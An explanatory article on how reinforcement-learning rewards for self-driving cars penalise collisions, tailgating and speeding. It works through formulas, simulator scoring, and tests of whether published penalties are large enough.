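# Reward penalties, shaping and constraints for safe reinforcement learning in autonomous driving

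## How a self-driving car learns from rewards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves at a task by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. For autonomous driving, engineers run a simulated car through a very large number of trips, score what happens on the road, and adjust the driving program to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. They must convey when to brake and how much room to leave through the score, or through limits and checks around it, because they do not write these instructions directly. A carelessly written score can produce a car that tailgates, speeds or stays parked.

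### The learning loop

Training repeats a short cycle. The car observes its surroundings, and the policy, the learned rule that maps observations to actions, picks a steering or speed command. The simulator then moves the traffic forward by a fraction of a second, and the reward function returns a number for that step, called the reward. A negative term in the reward, for an event such as a collision, is called a penalty. After a batch of steps, a learning algorithm updates the policy.

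The return is the sum of the rewards over a drive. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) explains that the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the drives the policy might produce. These drives differ because traffic varies and most policies choose partly at random during training. A policy that rarely causes a disaster can therefore still have a high average return, unless the penalty for the disaster is large.

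For example, a car is on a motorway, 10 km from its exit, with a target speed of 120 km/h (33.3 m/s). Fifty metres ahead, in the same lane, a lorry travels at 90 km/h (25 m/s). The car makes ten decisions a second, so the trip takes 3,000 steps at the target speed and 4,000 if the car follows the lorry the whole way. If the car neither slows nor changes lane, it hits the lorry in six seconds.

Most algorithms give less weight to the later of those 3,000 rewards. They multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and so maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.99, a collision five seconds after a lane change still counts for about 60 per cent of its penalty when the car decides whether to change lane. A reward one minute away counts for about a quarter of one per cent, so a bonus for reaching the exit has almost no effect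 on what the car does behind the lorry. Discounting also gives the car some incentive to hurry, because the same reward is worth more if it comes sooner. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) leaves out any bonus for arriving early for this reason. Knox and colleagues treat discounting as an aid to learning, not as part of the task definition, and compare drives by the plain sum. The plain and discounted sums can rank two drives differently, so a designer who checks a reward function on paper should also check it with the discount used in training.

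An episode is one attempt at a drive, from the starting position to the event that ends it. In the test suite of *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026), an episode ends when the car reaches its goal, collides or leaves the road. The car receives no rewards or penalties after an episode ends, which can work for or against safety. A crash forfeits any positive reward the car would have earned on the rest of the drive. But if every remaining step would have carried a small penalty for lost time, crashing avoids those penalties, so an early crash can score higher than a slow, safe trip.

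Many driving studies update the policy with a policy-gradient method, which makes actions more likely if they led to a higher return than expected and less likely if they led to a lower one. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) is a popular version that keeps each update small. It is model-free, meaning it doesn't need a model that predicts how traffic will evolve. Of the roughly 100 papers reviewed in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025), over 80 per cent used model-free methods.

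### Simulators and their scores

A policy crashes constantly early in training, so nearly all of this work takes place in simulation. CARLA, an open-source simulator built on a video-game engine, renders photorealistic streets and supplies camera, lidar and radar signals. *nuPlan* uses 1,500 hours of human driving that Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) collected for it in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. *MetaDrive*, by Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), assembles unlimited road layouts from standard blocks and gives up visual realism for speed. highway-env is a lightweight simulator with simple vehicle motion, in which the policy typically chooses among manoeuvres such as "change lane left" and fixed code handles the steering. According to Distelzweig and colleagues, PufferDrive, a newer simulator that omits camera images, runs roughly 9,000 times as many steps per second as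 nuPlan.

The meaning of a good result depends on the simulator. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) criticises photorealistic simulators such as CARLA for lacking real maps and realistic behaviour from other road users. nuPlan has real maps, but each test lasts only 15 seconds, and the surrounding traffic either replays its recorded movements without reacting to the car under test or follows a simple car-following rule.

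Two measures from CARLA's public leaderboard recur in the research. Route completion is the percentage of the route's distance that the car covers. The driving score multiplies route completion by an infraction factor, which starts at 1 and falls with each infraction, so a score of 100 means the car completed the route without infractions. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each infraction multiplies the factor by a fixed number. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* instead defines the factor as 1 / (1 + Σ cⱼnⱼ), where nⱼ is the number of infractions of type j and cⱼ is that type's coefficient.

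| Infraction | Version 2.0: multiply by | Version 2.1: coefficient c |
|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Collision with a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 |

CARLA made the change in March 2025 because entrants had found that they scored best by stopping partway through a route. Suppose a car hits another vehicle once in each fifth of the route. Under version 2.0 it scores 100 × 0.6⁵ = 7.8 for the whole route, but 40 × 0.6² = 14.4 if it stops at 40 per cent. Under version 2.1 finishing the route scores higher, at 22.2 against 16.7 for stopping early. Jaeger and colleagues report version 2.0 scores, which are not comparable with version 2.1 scores.

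Both versions measure progress as well as safety. A car that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian scores 50 under both, higher than a car that stops without incident after 40 per cent of the route. nuPlan's score is stricter about crashes. It averages progress, speed-limit compliance, comfort and the margin to a collision, but drops to zero if the car causes a crash.

### Which part of the car is trained

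A driving system has to perceive the road, plan where to go, and control the steering and pedals. Reinforcement learning is mostly used for planning, and sometimes for planning and control together. The policy of Jaeger and colleagues, for example, takes in a bird's-eye map of the road and surrounding traffic and outputs the driving command directly. The map is a privileged input, meaning exact simulator data that a real car would have to estimate from its sensors. In nuPlan, by contrast, the planner supplies a trajectory and a conventional controller steers the car along it, as *CarPlanner* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes.

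Imitating human drivers is still the dominant way to train systems that drive from camera images, according to *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026). But recordings of human driving contain few dangerous encounters and don't show what would have followed from the system's own mistakes. Once the car drifts into a situation that human drivers avoid, it has no examples to follow, and its errors compound. With reinforcement learning, the system learns from the consequences of its own actions, but it needs far more simulated driving and can learn only from the situations its simulator produces. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning performs better than imitation in unfamiliar situations, but lists too narrow a range of training scenarios as a frequent problem.

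Research in 2025 and 2026 combines the two methods in several ways. Jaeger and colleagues trained from scratch, with 300 million simulated steps in CARLA and 500 million in nuPlan. *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) began with imitation of expert driving, then used PPO to learn corrections to the path and speed that the imitation model proposed. On 36 long CARLA routes, the imitation model alone had a driving score of 18.4 and failed every route. After 100 million steps of reinforcement learning, the score was 39.9 and the success rate was 25 per cent. Rowe and colleagues used reinforcement learning only for a small "teacher" policy with privileged input, because the method takes too much computation for a large vision model. They then trained a camera-based policy to copy the teacher, so the reward influences the final policy only indirectly.

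### Why driving is hard to score

Driving has no built-in score, as chess does, so someone has to design the reward. Knox and colleagues explain why this is difficult. A trip can be judged on many attributes, including progress, travel time, collisions, obedience to traffic law, fuel use, wear on the vehicle and the passengers' experience. These are measured in different units, but the reward has to be a single number, so the designer must decide how many minutes of delay offset a given risk of injury. Passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and people who live beside the road would decide this differently, and the right balance may vary by region.

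Even progress is hard to measure with a simple formula. One option is the fraction of the route covered. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops exactly halfway with one that completes half its trips and declines to start the others. Both average 0.5 on this measure, but few passengers would consider being stranded halfway equivalent to having a ride cancelled. There is also no accepted test of whether one reward function is better than another. Designers commonly train a policy, watch it drive and judge the result by eye.

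Outcomes also come some time after the decisions that cause them. If the car pulls out to pass the lorry and a faster vehicle hits it from behind five seconds later, the car has made fifty decisions before the penalty comes, and the algorithm has to work out which of them mattered. This is one reason designers are tempted to add hints about how to drive.

A beginner policy crashes often, but crashes become rare as it improves. If a trained policy crashes once in 500,000 km, one crash takes an average of 50,000 trips of 10 km. At ten steps a second, that is 150 million steps, half as many as in the whole CARLA training run of Jaeger and colleagues. Training can therefore quickly separate a poor driver from a fair one, but it provides very little direct evidence for separating a good driver from an excellent one. So designers rely on more common warning signs, such as short gaps and hard braking,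 and must decide how heavily to penalize them.

### Where safety can enter

A safety requirement, such as not hitting a lorry, can be put in four places, and it takes a different form in each.

A penalty can form part of the true reward, which measures the outcomes the designer wants. For example, the car loses a fixed number of points if it hits the lorry. A shaping reward exists only to make learning easier. For example, the car earns a small bonus whenever it widens a short gap to the lorry, because wide gaps tend to precede trips without collisions. The algorithm receives only the sum of the two, which is why Knox and colleagues ask designers to write them down separately. It is not always clear which kind a penalty is. A tailgating penalty looks like shaping because short gaps predict crashes, but a short gap also frightens the lorry driver, which a designer may count as a bad outcome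 in itself.

A constraint handles unsafe behaviour separately from the reward. The designer records the behaviour as a cost, sets a limit on that cost, and looks for the policy with the highest return among those that stay within the limit. For example, the car may be within 25 metres of the lorry for at most two seconds of the trip, however much time a closer approach would save. MetaDrive includes a task of this kind, in which each collision with a vehicle, a traffic cone or a broken-down car adds to the cost.

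A safety filter is a component outside the policy that replaces unsafe actions before the car carries them out. For example, if the policy calls for acceleration when the gap is already too short to stop in, the filter applies the brakes. CARLA offers such a module, based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for safe distances. Penalties, shaping rewards and constraints affect the policy only during training, whereas a filter can act on every command while the car is driving.

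## Penalty terms for collisions, tailgating and speeding

Most reward functions for driving penalize crashes, but few penalize the risky driving that leads to them. Of the roughly 100 CARLA papers that Delavari and colleagues reviewed, 72 penalize collisions and 59 reward the car for keeping to a desired speed. Fewer than a dozen score how close the car comes to other road users, and seven penalize traffic violations such as running a red light. Researchers have proposed several formulas for each kind of behaviour, and these can give very different scores for the same situation.

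### Collisions

The simplest penalty is a fixed number x, which the car loses once when it hits something:

r = −x if the car collides, and 0 otherwise.

*Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026), a study of automated cars on motorways, sets the collision penalty at 50. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also uses 50, alongside a reward of 100 for reaching the destination, and *DiDrive* (2026) uses 100. These numbers aren't comparable between studies, because the effect of a penalty depends on the size of the other rewards. Simulators detect collisions reliably, so a fixed penalty is easy to implement. But Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that a gentle bump then receives the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed.

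Their review also describes a penalty that grows with the car's speed v at the moment of impact:

r = −x(v² + 0.5).

Squaring the speed makes physical sense because a car's kinetic energy also grows with the square of its speed. The 0.5 ensures that a collision at a standstill is still penalised. With x = 1 and speeds in metres per second, the penalty for a crash is 4.5 at 2 m/s, 100.5 at 10 m/s and 400.5 at 20 m/s. A car that can no longer avoid a crash can therefore reduce its penalty by about three-quarters by braking from 20 to 10 m/s first, whereas a fixed penalty would give it no incentive to brake.

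Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, use a milder version, −(0.5 + 0.5v/v_max), where v_max is the car's top speed. Before weighting, the penalty's magnitude is always between 0.5 and 1, which makes it easier to balance against other terms. However, a crash at walking pace then receives about half the penalty of one at full speed, which greatly understates the difference in harm.

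Both formulas depend on the car's own speed but not on the speed of whatever it hits. If the car in the motorway example, travelling at 33.3 m/s, runs into the back of the lorry, travelling at 25 m/s, the quadratic formula gives a penalty of about 1,112, the same as for hitting a wall at 33.3 m/s. Using the speed difference of 8.3 m/s instead would give a penalty of about 70.

A designer can also vary the penalty according to who is hit. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) subtracts 10 from the reward for hitting another vehicle, and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist or for leaving the road. Under these penalties alone, the car gains nothing by swerving off the road to avoid a cyclist, and loses an extra 5 by swerving off to avoid another vehicle. A designer who sets different penalties for different victims therefore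 also has to decide how each compares with the penalty for leaving the road.

According to the 2024 review, the type of victim and the severity of the damage are hard to establish outside a simulator, so the car's own speed is a more practical measure. This difficulty matters more for scoring real drives with the same function than for training in simulation, where exact data are available.

None of these formulas depends on who caused the crash. The driving score in *VehicleArena* (2026), a simulated city for testing several cars at once, does, dropping to zero only if the tested car causes a collision or runs a red light. Fault also matters in training, because in a simulator that replays recorded traffic, the vehicle behind doesn't react when the trained car slows down and may run into it. If the trained car receives the full penalty for each of these collisions, it learns not to brake.

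### Near misses

A penalty applied only at impact gives no direct information about near misses. A car that passes a lorry with 20 cm to spare earns the same reward as one that leaves two metres. The algorithm can still learn indirectly, because close passes sometimes end in contact. If one in a thousand does, and the penalty for contact is 100 points, the average penalty for a close pass is 0.1 points, but 999 out of 1,000 close passes incur no penalty at all. If the simulated lorries never drift within their lane, close passes never end in contact, and the penalty does not train the policy to leave more room.

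The usual remedy is to penalize near misses directly. In one paper reviewed by Delavari and colleagues, the reward drops by a moderate amount when a pedestrian enters a buffer zone around the car. This penalty is easy to understand, but it jumps from zero to the full amount at the edge of the zone.

*RefineDrive* (2026) uses a graded score instead. For each planned path, the simulator records the smallest margin to an obstacle, the smallest time margin before a collision, the margin to the edge of the drivable area, and when the path first violates each requirement. The score distinguishes slight violations from severe ones and favours safe paths with more room. Every safe path receives a reward of at least 2 and every unsafe path at most 1, so extra progress can never raise an unsafe path's reward above a safe one's.

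Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Self-evolution Algorithm for Autonomous Driving*, use a learned model of risk instead of a hand-written rule to decide when to apply a penalty. They first trained a simulated driver that decided at each step how many seconds ahead to plan. They reasoned that human drivers plan over shorter times when traffic is close, so a short planning time indicates danger. A second network then learned to predict the planning time from the positions and speeds of surrounding traffic. When the system detects a collision risk, the car in training loses 5 points. This method can detect dangers the designer did not anticipate, but the designer can no longer tell from a formula when the penalty will apply. The quality of the risk model also depends on the first driver, which was itself trained with a hand-written reward for speed, collisions and lane position.

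### Tailgating: distance, headway and time to collision

Tailgating can last for minutes, so its penalty applies at every step, and the total depends on how often the car makes decisions. At ten decisions a second, a penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 60 points a minute. At twenty, it adds up to 120, while the collision penalty, which applies once, stays the same. Multiplying the per-step tailgating penalty by the length of the step keeps the total per minute the same at either rate.

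The most direct approach is to penalize a short distance. Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, do this for a three-lane motorway. If another vehicle in the same lane is δ metres away and the minimum safe distance is δ₀, the car loses

e^−(δ − δ₀).

The penalty is 1 at the minimum distance, 0.37 one metre beyond it and less than 0.01 five metres beyond it. Any gap at or below the minimum counts as a collision and adds another 20 to the penalty. The car can therefore drive almost up to the minimum distance before the penalty becomes noticeable.

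*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (2019) uses a more gradual curve. The reward is zero beyond the safe distance d_safe, and inside it, at a gap of d metres, it is

exp(−(d − d_safe)² / (10·d_safe)) − 1.

With a safe distance of 40 m, the penalty is 0.22 at a gap of 30 m, 0.63 at 20 m and 0.89 at 10 m. The car gains nothing by dropping back further than 40 m, so the penalty doesn't encourage it to hold up traffic behind.

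No single distance suits every speed, however. Twenty metres is generous at walking pace, but a car at 33 m/s covers it in 0.6 seconds. Two measures adjust for this. Time headway is the gap divided by the car's own speed, and time to collision (TTC) is the gap divided by the closing speed, the rate at which the gap is shrinking. If the gap is constant or growing, TTC is infinite. The two measures can differ widely:

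| Situation | Gap | TTC | Headway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 33 m/s, lorry ahead at 25 m/s | 40 m | 5 s | 1.2 s |
| Car and lorry both at 25 m/s | 10 m | infinite | 0.4 s |
| Car at 25 m/s, vehicle ahead pulling away at 30 m/s | 10 m | infinite | 0.4 s |
| Car at 10 m/s, stationary queue ahead | 30 m | 3 s | 3 s |

In the general form given by the 2024 review, a TTC penalty is zero above a threshold and either constant or proportional to 1/TTC below it. With a threshold of 4 seconds, the car at 33 m/s receives no penalty until it is 32 m from the lorry. The 1/TTC penalty is then 0.25, rising to 1 at one second and 10 at a tenth of a second, so the largest penalties come just before impact.

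When both vehicles are travelling at 25 m/s, a car 10 m behind a lorry is tailgating dangerously, but it incurs no time-to-collision (TTC) penalty while their speeds match. Suppose the lorry brakes at 8 m/s² and the car brakes equally hard half a second later. The car would need a gap of at least 12.5 m to avoid hitting the lorry. During the half-second delay, TTC drops from infinity to 2.3 seconds, so the penalty begins only after the lorry has started braking, when the gap is already too short for the car's reaction time. The policy could learn from the consequences to keep further back if simulated lorries often braked this hard, but it can't learn this in steadily flowing traffic.

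In their 2024 review, Abouelazm and colleagues nevertheless consider TTC more suitable than headway or distance. They argue that a low TTC is specific to situations that need an immediate response, whereas a short headway isn't necessarily critical. The car behind a vehicle that is pulling away illustrates their point, since its headway is only 0.4 seconds but the gap grows by 5 m every second. This is a good argument for using TTC to detect emergencies, but a training penalty also has to produce good following habits, and TTC misses the most common form of tailgating. TTC also raises false alarms. The car approaching the stationary queue has a TTC of only 3 seconds, but it can stop in time by braking gently, at 1.7 m/s².

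Other measures that rely on closing speed have the same limitation. The "defensive-driving" reward in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (2025) combines proximity with braking distance but weights each vehicle ahead by the closing speed, so the weight is zero when the speeds match.

A designer can avoid the blind spot by using both time-to-collision (TTC) and headway. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds two times a TTC score to three times a headway score. The more often a headway occurs in NGSIM, a set of recordings of human traffic, the higher its score. This discourages both tailgating and excessively long gaps. But if many of the recorded drivers followed too closely, the car learns to do the same.

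A car that changes lanes also affects the vehicle behind it. *AD4RL* (2024) therefore discourages cutting in by including one term for the safe distance to the vehicle ahead and another for the vehicle behind. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) applies a headway threshold during lane changes, but records violations as a cost separate from the reward.

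Few researchers use any of these measures. In the CARLA review, two papers use TTC, and one of them also uses headway. Another three reward distance from nearby obstacles in general.

### The RSS safe distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the set of rules mentioned earlier as a CARLA module, comes from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. It includes a formula for the gap a car needs in case the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can. *Critical concrete scenario generation using scenario-based falsification* (2022) states it as

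d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − v_lead² / (2b_lead).

Here v is the car's speed, ρ is its response time, a is its maximum possible acceleration before it responds, and b is the braking it can reliably achieve. The vehicle ahead has speed v_lead and maximum braking b_lead. The first two terms give the distance the car covers before it responds. The third is the car's stopping distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the stopping distance of the vehicle ahead. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

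Take both vehicles at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the car and 8 m/s² for the lorry. The car covers 12.75 m before it responds and another 84.5 m while braking, and the lorry stops in 39.1 m. The required gap is therefore 58.2 m. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumptions (both vehicles at 25 m/s) | Required gap | As headway |
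|---|---|---|
| As above | 58 m | 2.3 s |
| Response time of 1 s | 78 m | 3.1 s |
| Car brakes at 6 m/s² | 30 m | 1.2 s |
| Car brakes at 8 m/s², like the lorry | 16 m | 0.6 s |
| Lorry brakes at 4 m/s², like the car | 19 m | 0.8 s |
| Both brake half as hard, as on a slippery road | 104 m | 4.1 s |

Most of the 58 m comes from assuming that the lorry can brake twice as hard as the car. If both can brake equally hard, the same formula gives less than a third of that distance. Yang and colleagues used expert experience and traffic regulations to set the safe distance in metres at 3.6 times the car's speed in metres per second, which is 90 m at 25 m/s.

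Unlike TTC, RSS identifies the steady tailgater, whose 10 m gap is too short under every assumption in the table. It also warns earlier on the approach. At 33 m/s behind a lorry at 25 m/s, the required gap under the original assumptions is 122 m, so the car is much too close at 40 m, even though its TTC is 5 seconds. The designer can turn the shortfall into a penalty, for example (d_min − d)/d_min, which gives 0.83 for the tailgater. In dense traffic, however, other drivers will merge into a 58 m gap, and each time the car has to drop back or accept the penalty.

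RSS was designed to determine responsibility, not to estimate risk. As *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) explains, a driver is responsible for an accident if they didn't respond properly once the situation became unsafe. There are no collisions if everyone follows the RSS rules, but a car that follows them can still be hit by a driver who doesn't.

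The 2024 review found no reinforcement learning study that had built RSS into its reward. In 2025 its three authors, working with a larger group, did so. Abouelazm and colleagues use a penalty that is largest when two vehicles touch and fades as they move apart. In one dimension it is

[(d/r)^p + 1]^−P,

where d is the gap, r is the desired clearance, and p and P control the shape of the curve. The penalty is 1 at zero gap and close to zero beyond the desired clearance. They calculate it twice, once with a fixed clearance typical of human drivers and once with a clearance that depends on the speeds and accelerations of both vehicles, following RSS. They also extend the method to oncoming traffic, crossing traffic and stationary obstacles. For vehicles travelling in the same direction the gap ahead matters most, while for oncoming vehicles the sideways gap does.

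At simulated intersections without traffic lights, collision rates were 21 per cent lower on average with the new reward than with the baseline reward functions, and the car also made more progress along its route. The added progress is encouraging because a policy can easily reduce collisions by driving less. The new reward also scales and ranks its terms differently, however, so the result doesn't show how much the risk penalty contributed. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (2026) uses a similar field of risk around surrounding vehicles and road edges, but treats it as a cost to be kept within a limit.

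### Speeding

Designers mainly control speed by penalizing the car for exceeding the limit or, much more often, by rewarding it for staying near a target speed, which is often the limit itself. In Delavari and colleagues' CARLA review, 59 papers have a speed-control term and only 13 have a separate speed penalty. Some of those 13 may not penalize speeding, because the category also includes penalties for cars that don't move.

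A penalty for speeding can be constant or graded. Abouelazm and colleagues subtract 1 whenever the car breaks a traffic rule, so driving 1 km/h over the limit is penalized as much as driving 50 km/h over. This penalty doesn't discourage a car that is already speeding from going faster, but a graded one does. If the penalty is proportional to the excess, it is ten times as large at 10 m/s over the limit as at 1 m/s over, and if it is proportional to the square of the excess, it is a hundred times as large. Squaring makes the penalty for very small violations almost zero, so the car will tend to cruise just above the limit if it also earns a reward for progress. According to the 2024 review, none of the published rewards it covered enforces the limit strictly. They penalize speeding in proportion to the violation, so the car can still speed when the reward for doing so outweighs the penalty.

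*VehicleArena* deducts 5 points when the car speeds for one to five seconds and 20 points when it speeds for longer. This works for testing finished systems, which is its intended purpose. As a training reward, it would create a loophole, because a car that has been speeding for more than five seconds would lose no more points by speeding for the rest of the trip.

Target-speed terms usually take one of three forms. Makantasis and colleagues penalize the squared difference from the desired speed, (v − v_d)², with a weight of 0.5. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) does the same with a desired speed of 15 m/s. The 2019 highway study described above uses exp(−(v − v_d)²/10) − 1, which never falls below −1. Other studies reward speed itself, scaled between a minimum and a maximum. The lane-change study that treats short headways as a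 cost, for instance, stops increasing the reward at the maximum speed but doesn't reduce it above that speed.

The first two shapes penalize slow driving as well as fast driving, which conflicts with staying safely behind the lorry. A car with a target of 33.3 m/s that follows at 25 m/s is 8.3 m/s too slow. With speeds in metres per second, the formula of Makantasis and colleagues subtracts about 35 at every one-second decision, more than the penalty of about 21 for a collision at the minimum distance. Lowering the weight isn't a simple fix, because they warn that a small weight can produce a car that creeps along or doesn't move at all. The exponential version can't outweigh the other terms in this way, but its penalty is already 0.999 at 8.3 m/s below the target, so the car gains almost nothing by speeding up a little.

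A fixed target speed also fails to adapt to conditions, which the 2024 review identifies as a common flaw. From 33.3 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² stops in 69 m. If rain halves its braking, it has to slow to 23.6 m/s to be able to stop in the same distance. The target-speed term penalizes the car for slowing down, by the same amount on a wet road as on a dry one. The same happens in fog, in heavy traffic and near a school at closing time. Even a well-chosen constant can be wrong in some places. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* uses a reference speed of 9 m/s (32.4 km/h) for intersections where the limit is 30 or 40 km/h, which is slightly too fast where the lower limit applies.

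Some designers vary the target speed. The 2019 highway study bases the desired speed on traffic, and *CORAL* (2026) regulates speed according to the shape of the route. The 2024 review recommends calculating the target from all relevant conditions, but acknowledges that this may be difficult on real roads. Another option is to have no target speed. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), the car earns a small constant reward at each step while it moves along the road at 2.5 m/s or more, plus a reward for each waypoint it reaches. Slowing from 33 to 24 m/s in the rain doesn't reduce the per-step reward, although the car reaches waypoints later.

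### Red lights and right of way

Running a red light is a discrete event, so most designers give it a fixed penalty. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, the penalty varies from 0 to 1 between simulated drivers, and each driver receives its own value as an input. A driver with a value near zero has almost no reason to stop. The researchers allowed this because they wanted a wide variety of drivers on the simulated roads.

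*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) trains a model that turns camera images and instructions into driving commands. The reward is the average score over all the rules that apply in the current scene, plus a bonus of up to 0.05 for the share of rules satisfied. This leaves out irrelevant rules, but it also makes the penalty for a violation depend on how many other rules apply. If a satisfied rule scores 1 and a broken one scores 0, running a red light lowers the reward by about 0.53 when two rules apply, but only about 0.11 when ten do. The penalty is therefore smaller at a complicated junction, where a violation is probably more dangerous.

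Right of way is harder to express because it depends on what other drivers are entitled to do. Some researchers use timing as a substitute. *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* calculates when each of two merging vehicles will reach the point where their lanes meet, and rewards a larger difference between the two times. If one vehicle is 100 m away and the other 80 m, both at 20 m/s, they arrive after 5 and 4 seconds, so the difference is one second. A larger difference reduces the risk of a collision, but the reward is the same whichever vehicle goes first, so a car can earn it by forcing its way in ahead of a driver who has priority. Only one paper covered by the 2024 review rewarded compliance with right of way itself.

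### Missing and redundant terms

If the reward has no term for something, the car will sacrifice it for any gain elsewhere. The 2024 review found that many studies leave out passenger comfort and that none considers fuel use. *VehicleArena* deducts points for changing lane or turning without signalling, reacting late to a pedestrian and stopping without a reason, but few training rewards include any of these safety-related penalties. Some researchers fill the gaps with examples of human driving. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* has no explicit terms for smoothness or completing the trip, and instead penalises departures from what an expert driver did.

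Redundant terms cause the opposite problem. When the car approaches a slower lorry, penalties for short distance, short headway and low TTC all increase together. Each weight may be sensible on its own, but the car responds to the total, which the designer never set directly. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), for instance, counts TTC twice. A low TTC reduces the reward for progress, and a near-critical TTC also adds a separate penalty. This may be intentional, but the designer has to adjust both terms together. Combining a target speed equal to the limit with a penalty for exceeding it also penalises speeding twice. Overlapping terms are still useful if each covers situations that the others miss, as headway and TTC do. A designer can check for redundancy by calculating each term separately on recorded drives and looking for terms that always rise and fall together.

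Terms can also work against each other. Two of the papers in the 2024 review penalize hard braking to make the ride more comfortable. The review warns that this may conflict with safety, since an emergency stop requires hard braking. One solution is to suspend the comfort penalty whenever TTC is below the danger threshold.

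## How large a penalty has to be

A collision penalty of 20 points means little on its own. Knox and colleagues offer two tests that compare it with the car's other rewards and express it as a plain statement about crashes. A designer can run both on paper before training.

### Crashing halfway or staying parked

The simpler test compares a car that drives faultlessly to the halfway point and then crashes with one that never leaves its parking space. Hardly anyone would choose a trip that is certain to end in a crash, so the parked car should have the higher return.

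Suppose the car in the motorway example earns w points per kilometre and loses C points in a crash, which ends the drive. Staying parked earns nothing. Crashing halfway along the 10 km trip earns 5w − C, so the parked car scores higher only if C is more than 5w, which is half the progress reward for the whole trip. With w = 1 and C = 20, the crash scores −15, which is worse than staying parked. With the same values on a 50 km trip, crashing halfway scores 25 − 20 = 5, which is better than staying parked.

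### The indifference point

A reward function that passes may still favour very dangerous driving, because real policies crash on some trips and complete others. The indifference point is the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. If the car completes a share p of its trips and crashes halfway through the rest, the two are equal when

p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash) = G(parked),

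where G is the return. The number of completed trips per crash, n = p/(1 − p), is then

n = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(parked)].

For the motorway trip this gives n = (C − 5w)/10w, or 1.5 with C = 20 and w = 1. For every crash, the car then drives one and a half full trips and one half trip, which is 20 km in all. The indifference point is C/w kilometres per crash for any trip length, because over K kilometres with one crash the car earns wK and loses C, and these are equal when K = C/w.

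With these numbers, a car that crashes every 21 km scores higher than one that stays parked. For driving and staying parked to score equally at one crash per 500,000 km, the penalty must be 500,000 points.

The indifference point exists only if C exceeds half the trip's progress reward. If C is smaller, n is negative, and even a car that crashes halfway through every trip scores higher than a parked one.

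The test works with any safe alternative the car can reach reliably, not just parking. On the motorway, that could be following the lorry. Suppose the designer adds a time penalty of 0.01 points a second. Overtaking at once takes 300 seconds and returns 10 − 3 = 7 points, while following the lorry takes 400 seconds and returns 6. A crash while pulling out returns about −20. Overtaking therefore has the higher expected return as long as fewer than one attempt in 27 ends in a crash. At that break-even rate, a commuter who overtook once a day would crash about once a month. To lower the break-even rate to one in a million, the crash penalty would have to be about a million points, because overtaking gains only one point.

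### What the tests found in published work

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. Thirteen came from leading robotics and machine-learning venues and six from venues specialising in autonomous driving. Knox's team chose ten for close study and wrote to the researchers for details missing from the papers, such as the length of a time step. Collisions appeared impossible in one of the ten, which left nine.

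Seven of the nine reward functions gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. One of the seven came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The returns for six of the other reward functions, rounded, show how large the errors can be:

| Driving task | Parked | Crash halfway | Completed trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow driving through a crowd | −120 | −2,342 | −31 |
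| Crossing an intersection with blocked views | −1 | −10 | 0.8 |
| Roundabout | −50 | 602 | 1,225 |
| Motorway with overtaking | 0 | 674 | 1,358 |
| Town driving, choosing manoeuvres | −3,711 | 175 | 550 |
| Town driving, following a set path | 25 | 599 | 1,200 |

The roundabout reward gives up to 5 points for speed every tenth of a second and subtracts 10 for a collision. A car can therefore earn back the penalty in about two-tenths of a second. The town-driving reward in the last row subtracts 1 for a crash, the same amount the car earns in one step at its target speed.

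The crowd and intersection rewards passed, but with indifference points of 1.02 km and 0.11 km per crash. (The appendix of the paper prints a crash return of −515.71 for the crowd task. The reward formula gives −2,342, and only this value leads to the published 1.02 km.)

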